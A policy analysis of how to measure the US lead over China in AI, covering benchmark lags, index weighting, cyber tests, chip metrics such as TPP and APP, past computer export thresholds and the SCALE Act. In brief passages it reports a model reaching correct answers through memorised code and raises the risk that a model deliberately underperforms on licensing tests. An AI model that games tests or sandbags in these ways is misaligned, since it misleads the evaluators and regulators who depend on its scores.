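| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Closed models open to the public | Artificial Analysis scores | About 3 |

Four of these six estimates measure the gap between open and closed models rather than the gap between China and the United States. The distinction has made little practical difference in 2026 because the best open-weight models are Chinese. But if a Chinese company built a stronger model and did not release its weights, the open-weight figures would overstate the American lead.

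Whether the tests are public seems to matter more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. That difference alone could explain why Edwards and Emberson found a gap of four months and CAISI found one of eight, although the two studies also covered different skills.

An index's scoring method can also change. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the software developer Simon Willison noted that Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By late November, Artificial Analysis had changed its method and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, then reported scores of 47 for Kimi and 65 for Fable and put the Chinese lag at up to nine months. Raschka's figure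 of three months came a week later. A gap of 18 points can be consistent with a short lag if American models gained most of those points recently, but an official who had both figures would have trouble knowing which to use.

Analysts do not even agree on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In CAISI's charts, the American lead over China is growing, while The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that it stays roughly constant on the Artificial Analysis index. UK AISI found that open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities was six to ten months through most of 2025 but had since shrunk to four to seven months.

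All of these figures depend on which models the analysts could test. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, the publicly available GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The American lead is 19 points without the restricted model and 36 with it. Models that nobody outside the company has tested may widen it further. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Epoch AI cautions that the true lag may exceed four months because closed laboratories hold back their most advanced models.

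Chinese companies hold models back too. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. The US government can ask American developers for their internal results but has to guess at Chinese ones. Counting only the American unreleased models would exaggerate the US lead, so the safest published comparison is probably between released models, with a warning that these may not include either side's best.

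### How weights can decide who is ahead

Anyone who builds a combined score must also decide how much each skill counts. Suppose the exporter has model A and the rival has model B.

| Model | Cyber | Science | Coding | Equal weights | Science 70%, others 15% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 80 | 80 | 74.5 |
| B | 60 | 85 | 80 | 75 | 80.5 |

With equal weights, A leads by 5 points. If science counts for 70%, B leads by 6. Because the two tie in coding, the ranking depends only on the relative weights of cyber and science, and B leads whenever science counts more than twice as much as cyber. A rule that required the exporter to be in the lead would permit a transfer under equal weights and forbid it under the 70% science weighting.

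Neither of the main indices bases its weights on a judgement about national security. CAISI weights its domains equally, which is simple and hard to manipulate, but there is no particular reason why high-school mathematics should count as much as cyberattacks. The ECI derives its weights from a statistical fit, which gives more influence to benchmarks that distinguish models well, even if those benchmarks have nothing to do with security.

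Real test results show the same problem. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on the ECI. A government that relied on the index would have treated them as interchangeable, even though Fable's lead would have been a good reason to control it more tightly if the government cared about research assistance.

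One way to avoid the weighting problem is to measure each domain separately. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes this approach for mathematics and software engineering. The method keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from one domain's benchmarks. A model with a general score of 155 might have a mathematics score of 160. A rule could require a minimum lead in every domain, but in the example above that would block all transfers, because A already trails in science. More realistically, a government would require a lead only in the one or two domains it fears most.

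Even within a single domain, which model leads can depend on the benchmark. Z.ai's own results put GLM-5.3 ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, but behind both on ExploitBench. Kimi K3's relative performance also varies across domains. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But it achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

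The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as a possible explanation for the gap. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trained its model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that skill. If this is right, the rival lags most in the skills that American companies refuse to sell, and an average across all skills will understate the American lead where it matters most.

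### Test conditions and worn-out tests

The same model can get very different scores on the same test depending on the setup. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Astra is therefore 21 points ahead on the best reported scores but almost 9 points behind when both models use the standard setup.

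Testing all models with the same setup is fairer for ranking them. But a model's score with software adapted to it may be more relevant for judging a transfer, since a rival that obtained the model could adapt its own software to it.

Smaller testing choices also affect scores. Z.ai's recommended prompt for mathematics raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5% to 10% in CAISI's tests. On ExploitBench, the same model scored 21.4% in CAISI's own July report, with an error of 0.9 points, and 24% in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Neither report explains the difference, which is nearly three times the stated error. UK AISI says it made no special effort to get the best performance from open-weight models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

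CAISI switched off the external filters on the American models to measure their full capability. That is the right comparison for a transfer of weights, because the recipient can run the model without filters. But a customer with hosted access gets the filtered version, which may be much less useful for an attack.

Tests also become less useful for comparing models as the models improve. On the three mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's May report, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%, which is almost no evidence of which model is better at mathematics. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off between a test's precision and how long it stays useful. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test is precise over a narrow range of ability, and models soon outgrow it. If the difficulties vary widely, the test lasts longer but has few questions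 at any one level, so its results are noisier unless it is much larger. Anyone who maintains a legal threshold would have to keep replacing the tests and hope that the new ones measured the same thing.

Published tests also become less reliable because models may have seen the answers in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, but by 34 on the unpublished PortBench. The two tests demand somewhat different skills, so leaked answers may explain only part of the difference between these gaps. The evidence of memorisation is more direct for GLM-5.3. In tests by the security company Irregular, memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

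### From test scores to military use

Governments mostly care about a lead because of what a rival's armed forces or intelligence services could do with a model, and benchmarks measure that only indirectly. Some of the closest public tests are in cybersecurity. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded from this that it can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. The simulation is weak evidence about an attack on a defended military network, because it has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the target that its designers built in.

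A model that is months behind may still be good enough to do serious harm. GLM-5.3 trailed by six or seven months on Epoch AI's cyber index. Yet Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from October that the model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. A comparative threshold would miss this danger because the size of the American lead does not affect whether an unpatched browser is safe.

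Test scores also leave out price. UK AISI estimates that one full run on its simulated network cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The cheaper model gets less far on each attempt, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. A military's chips limit how many copies of a model it can run at once, which is one reason to measure computing power instead of test scores.

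Whether a developer works with the armed forces also matters. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) has an annex on Z.ai and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and warns that Chinese models may differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A small lead over a company that supplies a military may matter more than no lead over one that makes translation software. Test scores can show officials what a model can do under certain conditions, but they also need intelligence about who uses it and for what purposes.

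### What could support a legal threshold

Points on a general index are the weakest option because the units are arbitrary, the scores change when the data change, and a private organisation may revise the index at any time. Months are easier to understand and remain usable if the scale changes, but the margin of error is wide. Estimates for GLM-5.2 range from four months to seven, and the estimate for Kimi K2.6 can vary from five months to eight depending on the method of counting back. An official should probably assume an error of at least two months in either direction, before allowing for unreleased models.

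Suppose a law required a lead of six months. With a two-month margin of error, officials could be fairly confident that the lead met the requirement if it measured above eight months, and that it did not if it measured below four. Nearly every estimate in the table of 2026 results falls between four and eight months. The outcome would then depend on the law's rule for uncertain cases, so a six-month threshold would in practice work much like a presumption of approval or denial.

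The published intervals can overstate or understate the uncertainty in the gap between models. In the data from Edwards and Emberson, the 90% interval for each leading model is about 10 points wide, and the intervals for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 overlap. But subtracting one score from another cancels errors that affect all models alike. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Epoch AI's interval for the average gap of 8 points is 7 to 11 points. If 8 points correspond to four months, that interval is 3.5 to 5.5 months. A legal threshold should therefore use an interval for the gap itself, though even this leaves out uncertainty from the choice of tests.

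A narrower comparison looks more promising than estimating one country's lead over another. Officials could compare the model an exporter wants to transfer with the best model the recipient already has, in a domain that the rule names. If an American company had proposed giving Claude Opus 4.8 to a state whose best model was GLM-5.2, CAISI's figures would have shown scores of 38.1% and 21.4% on ExploitBench. That 16.7-point gap is far larger than the 2.6 points by which GLM-5.2's score varied between two reports. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, the two models scored 90.9% and 91.4%, a tie within the margin of error. Officials could reasonably have concluded that the transfer would add a lot to the recipient's hacking ability, and that the GPQA Diamond result was no reason to refuse it.

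This approach would still require testers to fix the tests in advance, keep them private and run both models under comparable conditions, but nobody would have to convert points into months or weigh cyber against science. However, if the tests are private, a company that is refused a licence cannot easily check the result. An exporter that wants permission also gains from a low score, so testers would have to watch for deliberate underperformance, whereas today they mostly worry about inflated results.

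Capability assessments can be fast enough for licensing decisions. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, within the 30 days that departments have to review a licence application. Its joint report on Kimi K3 appeared after one week, but the report rated overall cyber capability from a single benchmark, so the rating had a wider interval than those for other models. A regulator could use a quick test to screen applications and save the full suite for close cases.

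The tester's independence may be harder to secure. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides on export licences and has a mission to promote American business. In August 2026 the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the department that CAISI had stopped publishing its results on how Chinese models manipulate content. Those results have little to do with the size of the lead, but a tester that can choose which results to publish can influence whether a transfer appears to meet the threshold.

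## Chip and training-compute figures as stand-ins for capability

Capability tests are slow and open to dispute, so most export rules for computing limit something easier to measure, either the number of arithmetic operations a machine can perform each second or the number used to train a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) lists the criteria for a computer's performance rating: it should be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit and expressed as a single number. An exporter can usually work out the number from a public data sheet before the product ships.

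Chip and training-compute figures don't measure the other things that turn computing power into capability, such as memory, software, data and the buyer's skill. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), describes a Department of Energy study of how fast computers would help different countries with nuclear weapons research. The benefit depended heavily on whether a country had good data from nuclear tests. China stood to gain the most, particularly if a treaty banned all testing. Russia would gain less because it had already tested so much, and a country new to nuclear weapons could design a rudimentary one on a personal computer. A computer with a given rating could therefore help one country a great deal and another hardly at all.

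### Computer thresholds from 1984 to 2002

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their exports of the ten or so fastest computers. A list like that can work as a comparative threshold, because older machines drop off it as faster ones appear. But the two governments did not publish their terms, and *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) reports that manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments switched to a published threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), using a formula for each machine's maximum speed called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP).

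The threshold soon changed. The table's figures come mainly from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). From 1996 on, they apply to civilian buyers in about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Announced | Threshold (MTOPS) | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Washington had wanted 2,000, but Japan objected |
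| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | One limit for civilian and military buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | President Clinton favoured ending the controls |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | High enough for a server with 32 Intel Itanium processors |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months on average. Ordinary computers were improving so fast that a new desktop in 2004 rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, at least four times the 1994 limit for a supercomputer. The increases also removed controls on machines that had been good enough for serious military work. By one often repeated account, the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, below the 1994 limit.

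### The search for a defensible number

The Commerce Department paid for the study by Goodman and colleagues because it wanted a better basis for the threshold than bargaining with industry. They argued that a useful threshold must lie between two bounds. Below the lower bound, computers are so small, numerous and easy to resell or upgrade that governments can't keep track of them. The upper bound is the computing power that important military uses require, since a higher threshold would release the machines the policy is meant to withhold.

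In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found a group of military research uses that started at about 7,000 and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, that started at about 10,000. A threshold could therefore be set between roughly 5,000 and 7,000. But they expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, it would no longer be possible to set a threshold below the research uses within about two years, and the operational uses would become uncontrollable soon afterwards. They recommended a review at least once a year.

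The government adopted 7,000 as the limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, but 2,000 for military buyers. GAO found that officials could not explain why they had chosen the lower limit when Goodman and colleagues had judged anything below 4,000 uncontrollable. GAO also criticised the study for offering little evidence of where controls stop working. For instance, its estimates of how many units become hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand. Goodman and colleagues also had not assessed what rival countries could do with the machines, although the government had asked them to. Goodman replied that the government did not collect the necessary data.

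GAO's own enquiries suggested that countries such as China could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. This suggests that the government gave up some control earlier than it had to, though it does not quite refute the study, which was mostly concerned with American machines leaking out through resale. According to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999), the immediate effects were that licence applications fell from 459 in 1995 to 125 in 1997, and China bought 77 high-performance computers without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997.

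Goodman and Wolcott repeated the exercise in 1998 with Patrick Homer. Their *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before. Fast computers had plenty of military uses, but it was getting harder to find one that was extremely important, that a rival would probably pursue, and that the rival could not carry out on machines it could get anyway.

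### What the auditors wanted the number to mean

After American computers turned up at a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Congress passed a law that made the president justify each further increase in the export-control threshold. He had to report whether foreign suppliers sold comparable machines, all the military uses of computers at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO repeatedly found these reports inadequate.

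The report supporting the increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS predicted that ten named companies would be selling 32-processor Itanium servers by early 2002. When auditors called the companies for GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only one was making such a machine. The government had relied on information from industry representatives, who had an obvious interest in a higher limit.

The other weakness was clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters of uncontrolled machines had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. It is less clear how much this mattered, because officials at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match stand-alone supercomputers. If that analysis was right,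 clustering damaged the policy less than the raw figures suggest. It would also mean that MTOPS was an even worse guide to capability, because two systems with equal ratings could differ greatly in what they could do.

GAO and the executive branch long disagreed, in part over whether the threshold should be absolute or comparative. The law required an absolute assessment of what a buyer could do with a given machine, but the executive branch mostly reasoned comparatively, about which machines were already widespread and how to stay ahead. In its 2006 report, it said that controlling only the most advanced systems would preserve an American technological lead, and the Defense Department told GAO that computing changed too fast for it to be practical to analyse every military use. GAO answered in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that a computer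 which is obsolete for the US government may still have military value to another country. Both were right, but no single number could both preserve the American lead and reflect what a buyer could do with an older machine.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

By 2005, CTP was also ranking computers poorly. It overrated machines built from mass-market processors relative to specialised supercomputers. Some calculations required a manufacturer's confidential design details, and even with those, experts could not always agree on the result. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, adopted a replacement in December 2005, and the United States put it into effect on 24 April 2006.

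Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that most scientific simulation needs:

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *W*ₙ*R*ₙ

*R* is each processor's maximum rate in trillions of operations per second. *W* is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and come closer to their maximum speed in practice. The result is in "weighted teraflops". The president set the new threshold at 0.75, but GAO could not find the basis for that figure in the agencies' documents. Of the 29 computers the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 fell below the new limit.

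A computer's APP depends heavily on which processors the formula adds together, as the guide's own examples show. An ordinary 2.6 GHz processor of the time performed two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion a second, and so contributed 0.00156 to a computer's APP. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 of them had an APP of about 1.6, more than twice the limit. But if a buyer used standard Ethernet to connect 1,024 similar processors in groups of four, the rules counted only one group. The APP was then 0.00624, less than 1% of the limit, and adding more groups did not change it.

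With this exemption, the government stopped trying to control clusters that anyone could build from ordinary parts. APP's restriction to 64-bit arithmetic later became a larger problem, because AI developers found they could train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, and a chip that did only 16-bit arithmetic would have an APP of zero.

### From the October 2022 limits to total processing performance

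BIS's October 2022 controls therefore used a different measure for AI chips. They covered a chip if its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length came to at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second (312 × 16 = 4,992) and 600 GB/s links.

The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia designed chips for China that failed one. The A800 kept the A100's full arithmetic speed but had slower links, at 400 GB/s, and the H800 was a similar version of the faster H100. Slower links make it harder to train a model across thousands of chips, but programmers can partly compensate by moving less data between chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

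In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test and made total processing performance (TPP) decisive. TPP is still speed multiplied by bit length, using whichever bit length gives the highest result. For Nvidia's H200, it is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. For AMD's MI325X, it is 1,300 × 16 = 20,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps manufacturers from changing the score by quoting a different precision. The H200 performs about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, but each counts half as much, so its TPP stays the same. The rule also excludes the higher speeds manufacturers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

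If the rule limited only TPP, manufacturers could avoid it by splitting a large chip into several small ones. If Nvidia cut an H100 into eight equal pieces, each would have a TPP of 1,979, far below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could connect them again. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has an area of 814 mm² and a density of about 19.4, and each piece would have the same density. The strictest tier of the rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so all eight pieces would need a licence. A manufacturer can still lower the density by spreading the same circuits over more silicon, but that makes the chip more expensive.

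A milder tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for most chips, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia announced the H20 for China within about a month of the new rule. The chip had a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 limit, and a density of 2.9, just below the 3.2 limit.

### Why memory bandwidth matters

The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP. Yet IFP, a Washington think tank that urged the government to block the H20's sale, reported that it was about 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a trained model). This is possible because the H20 has higher memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory.

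| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 | 6,000 |

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token a chip generally has to read the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them about 48 times a second and an H20 about 57 times, which makes the H20 19% faster. The arithmetic for each token takes far less time than the reading, so most of the H100's extra arithmetic speed goes unused. The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because it can then read the weights once and use them for everyone's next token. The H100 remains much faster for the initial training of a large model, which involves far more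 arithmetic for each read.

When BIS wrote the 2022 and 2023 limits, the main concern was training, and TPP is a reasonable measure of a chip's value for training. Since then, developers have improved their models by letting them reason at length before answering, and by training them on their successful attempts at many problems. Both methods involve a lot of inference. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips also limits both TPP, to 21,000, and memory bandwidth, to 6,500 GB/s.

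The MI325X reaches 99% of that TPP ceiling and 92% of the bandwidth ceiling, so officials seem to have drawn the limits around chips they had already decided to allow. If so, the limits reflect a decision about particular products and are a poor guide to what capability would be dangerous.

### Training compute as a measure of a model

For models, the nearest equivalent to TPP is training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's learned numbers) per token of training data. Training a trillion-parameter model on about 17 trillion tokens would therefore require 10²⁶ operations. That would take roughly three months on 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed.

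A regulator can estimate training compute from the developer's plans before the model exists, whereas a benchmark requires a model to test. But training compute is harder to verify than a chip's speed because it does not appear on any data sheet, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's records or guess.

The short-lived American control on model weights used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which according to CSIS was ten times the 10²⁵ level of GPT-4, Gemini 1 Ultra and Claude 3 Opus. But better training methods and data reduce the operations a developer needs. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute required for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If that pace continued, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model two years later with an eighth of the operations, or 1.25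 × 10²⁵, only a little above the GPT-4 level. Across the plausible range, the two-year reduction would be between about 3-fold and 28-fold.

Training-compute figures also leave out much of what happens after the main training run. If a developer distills one model from another, the new model's total will not include the operations used to train the original. Better software around a model, such as the adapted setup that raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, can improve performance without adding to the total.

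A user can also spend more compute on each task. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten simulated network attacks. If its true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give about a 90% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are probably not independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, but an attacker with many chips can still get more out of the same weights than one with few.

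### How quickly each figure goes out of date

| Figure | What makes it obsolete | Pace so far |
|---|---|---|
| CTP | Faster mass-market processors and clustering | The threshold doubled about every 13 months |
| APP | Useful work at less than 64-bit precision | By 2022, BIS needed another measure for AI chips |
| Operations combined with link speed | Chips with slower links | BIS took a year to close the gap |
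| TPP and performance density | Work that depends on memory bandwidth | BIS took about 18 months to restrict the H20 |
| Training compute | Better training methods, later improvements and more compute per task | The compute needed for a given result halves in about 8 months |

Steady hardware progress is the easiest of these changes to plan for. If the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, a chip at a fixed TPP limit that is half as fast as the best chip today will be about a quarter as fast as the best chip 1.9 years from now. A fixed cap on a country's total computing power also shrinks relative to the best hardware. CSIS calculates that an allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s. Eventually cheap products pass the limit too, as desktop computers did in the 1990s. The October 2023 limit already covered a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090,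 which has a TPP of about 5,285.

Better algorithms loosen a fixed compute limit in one sense, while the growth of computing tightens it in another. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute behind the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the leader would use 16 to 25 times as much after two years, while a rival at the limit would use the same amount as before. If both sides learn the new methods, the rival falls further behind but can build models that were beyond its reach when the government set the limit. A government that cares about its lead would then have reason to raise the threshold, and one that fears a particular capability, such as help with cyberattacks, would have reason to lower it.

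Redesigned products are the hardest to anticipate. The annual review that Goodman and colleagues proposed would keep up reasonably well with hardware, but Nvidia needed only about a month to announce a chip that complied with the 2023 rule. A regulator can respond faster if it can restrict any product that matches a named chip in some important respect, as the US government did with the H20. Exporters then lose some of the certainty that made a published number attractive, because they can no longer tell from the data sheet alone whether a sale will remain legal.

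## Export limits tied to what the rival can already make

A chip limit tied to the rival's own production rises only when the rival improves, so officials don't have to guess how fast a fixed figure will go out of date. American export law has contained a version of this idea since 1977, when Congress directed the president not to restrict goods that foreign suppliers sold freely, in significant quantities and at comparable quality. This test, known as foreign availability, was meant to remove controls that no longer worked, though the president could keep a control if lifting it would harm national security. A bill introduced in April 2026 would instead use similar reasoning to cap sales of AI chips to China.

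### The foreign-availability test

BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* still lists four criteria for deciding whether an item is available abroad. The destination country must be able to make the item or buy it from a third country, and the source must be outside the United States. The item must be comparable to the controlled American one in quality, including function, technological approach, performance and service life. Enough of it must be available to defeat the purpose of the control. For a destination such as China or Russia, that means enough to meet the country's military needs, so that American exports would not contribute significantly to its military potential.

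If the Secretary of Commerce finds foreign availability, the department must lift the national-security control or approve the licence, unless it has a foreign-policy reason to refuse or the president overrides the finding. A president who overrides it must try to persuade the other suppliers' governments to end the availability. When a company uses foreign availability to challenge a single refusal, any approval covers only the quantity in that application, and BIS does not intend a series of such approvals to add up to a sufficient quantity.

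The test rarely led to decontrol. By July 1987, according to GAO, the Commerce Department had started 35 assessments and completed nine. Two led to decontrol, one of automatic wafer saws and the other of a type of infrared detector. In three cases officials decided that the goods had not needed a licence anyway, and in four they found no foreign availability. The nine took 16 months on average, although the law envisaged 90 days. The Defense Department often disputed findings of foreign availability but had never opposed a negative finding, and Commerce was reluctant to publish a finding that Defense disputed. GAO (1987) told Congress that the wafer saws were still not fully free of controls 29 months after the study began. GAO's *Implementation of the Foreign Availability Provisions of the Export Administration Act* (1987) also found that amendments passed in 1985 to reduce the number of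 controlled products had not done so.

The only case on BIS's web page about these assessments dates from 2014 and 2015. A trade association had argued that China already made plasma etching machines, which carve circuits into silicon, as good as the controlled American ones. American officials visited a Chinese manufacturer and a factory that used its equipment, and their positive finding appeared in the Federal Register (2015) five months after the assessment began. BIS still kept the control, but it asked the State Department to propose removal to the other Wassenaar countries. In May, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2015), it made the machines eligible for an existing licence exception. BIS seems to expect little demand for the procedure. Its *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, which estimates the paperwork, assumed two respondents, who would each spend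 255 hours.

### Moolenaar's rolling technical threshold

In July 2025 the Commerce Department let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, three months after stopping the sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected and asked for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above what China could make (Nextgov, *Resuming NVIDIA’s AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*). He set out the details in a letter of 25 August to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and called the idea a rolling technical threshold (House Select Committee on China, 2025).

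Under Moolenaar's proposal, BIS would compare chips on four measures it already used: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Each year the intelligence agencies would assess, with medium or high confidence, how good a chip China could make and how many. American companies could then sell chips at most marginally better than the best one China produced at commercial scale. A cap would also limit China's total computing power, from domestic and imported chips, to 10% of the American total. Moolenaar wanted the cap to prevent "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". Chinese customers renting chips from American cloud companies would face the same technical threshold.

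Moolenaar chose China's production as the reference point because a limit tied to American chips rises with each new generation of them, whether or not China's own chips improve. He argued that selling chips even moderately better than China's own would help Chinese companies compete with American AI developers and cloud providers. In a July speech, he also said the United States must never suffer a military defeat enabled by American chips that "far exceeded what China could have otherwise produced".

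Exporting a chip no better than one the rival can already get in whatever quantity it wants should cause little erosion, but the rival's supply may be limited. Moolenaar's letter cites the Commerce Department's projection that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend chips domestically in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips. A country that short of chips gains computing power from every chip it imports, including those no better than its own.

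### The SCALE Act, clause by clause

Moolenaar turned the idea into a US House bill on 15 April 2026, the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026) (SCALE Act, H.R. 8306). It would require the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence to publish measures of AI hardware within 180 days of enactment, covering at least processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory. The bill does not list performance density, but Commerce could add it.

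The two officials would then report to Congress on the chips that China and other "countries of concern" make, hold and rent abroad. Those countries include Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The bill doesn't require any particular level of confidence in the intelligence. It also doesn't make clear when new reports would be due, because it ties each one to an "update" of the measures but doesn't let Commerce change them until two years after the first report.

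Within a year of enactment, and at least annually after that, Commerce would set an upper limit for each item at no more than 110% of the performance of the rival's most capable qualifying chip. Commerce would refuse any application above that limit. A chip below it would not automatically get a licence, since the bill does not direct Commerce to approve any sale. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026) adds that companies on the Entity List, which places foreign companies under special export restrictions, would remain restricted.

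The rival's chip qualifies only if its maker produces it in sustained volume, enough to meet at least 25% of the annual demand for AI hardware from all companies of concern. This requirement is stricter than the old foreign-availability test in one way, because commercial demand is probably far greater than military needs. But it is looser in another, because a chip can qualify even if three-quarters of demand goes unmet.

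**Denial if no chip qualifies.** If none of the rival's chips reaches 25%, Commerce must refuse all applications, however weak the American chip is.

Commerce could lower the limit only if it told Congress in writing that a "specific and identified national security threat" made the reduction necessary. The bill does not settle what happens if a chip qualifies one year and falls below 25% the next. The denial clause would then require Commerce to refuse every application, while the clause on lowering seems to preserve the old limit. The denial clause would probably prevail, because it governs how officials review applications and does not set a new limit.

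Commerce would apply a presumption of denial to any sale that would push the rivals' total hardware above 5% of the American total. The count includes chips the rivals make and chips they can use remotely. If the United States has 1,000,000 units of computing power and the rivals have 45,000, an order for 6,000 would trigger the presumption, but one for 4,000 would not. The 5% limit is half the 10% that Moolenaar proposed eight months earlier.

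The 5% test might decide more applications than the 110% limit. In another letter to Lutnick, from December 2025, the House Select Committee on China (2025) put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%. Five per cent of that is less than 4% of the world total, so China would be under the cap only if it held less than 15% of the computing power outside the United States. China ranks second and probably holds more than that, in which case every application would face a presumption of denial.

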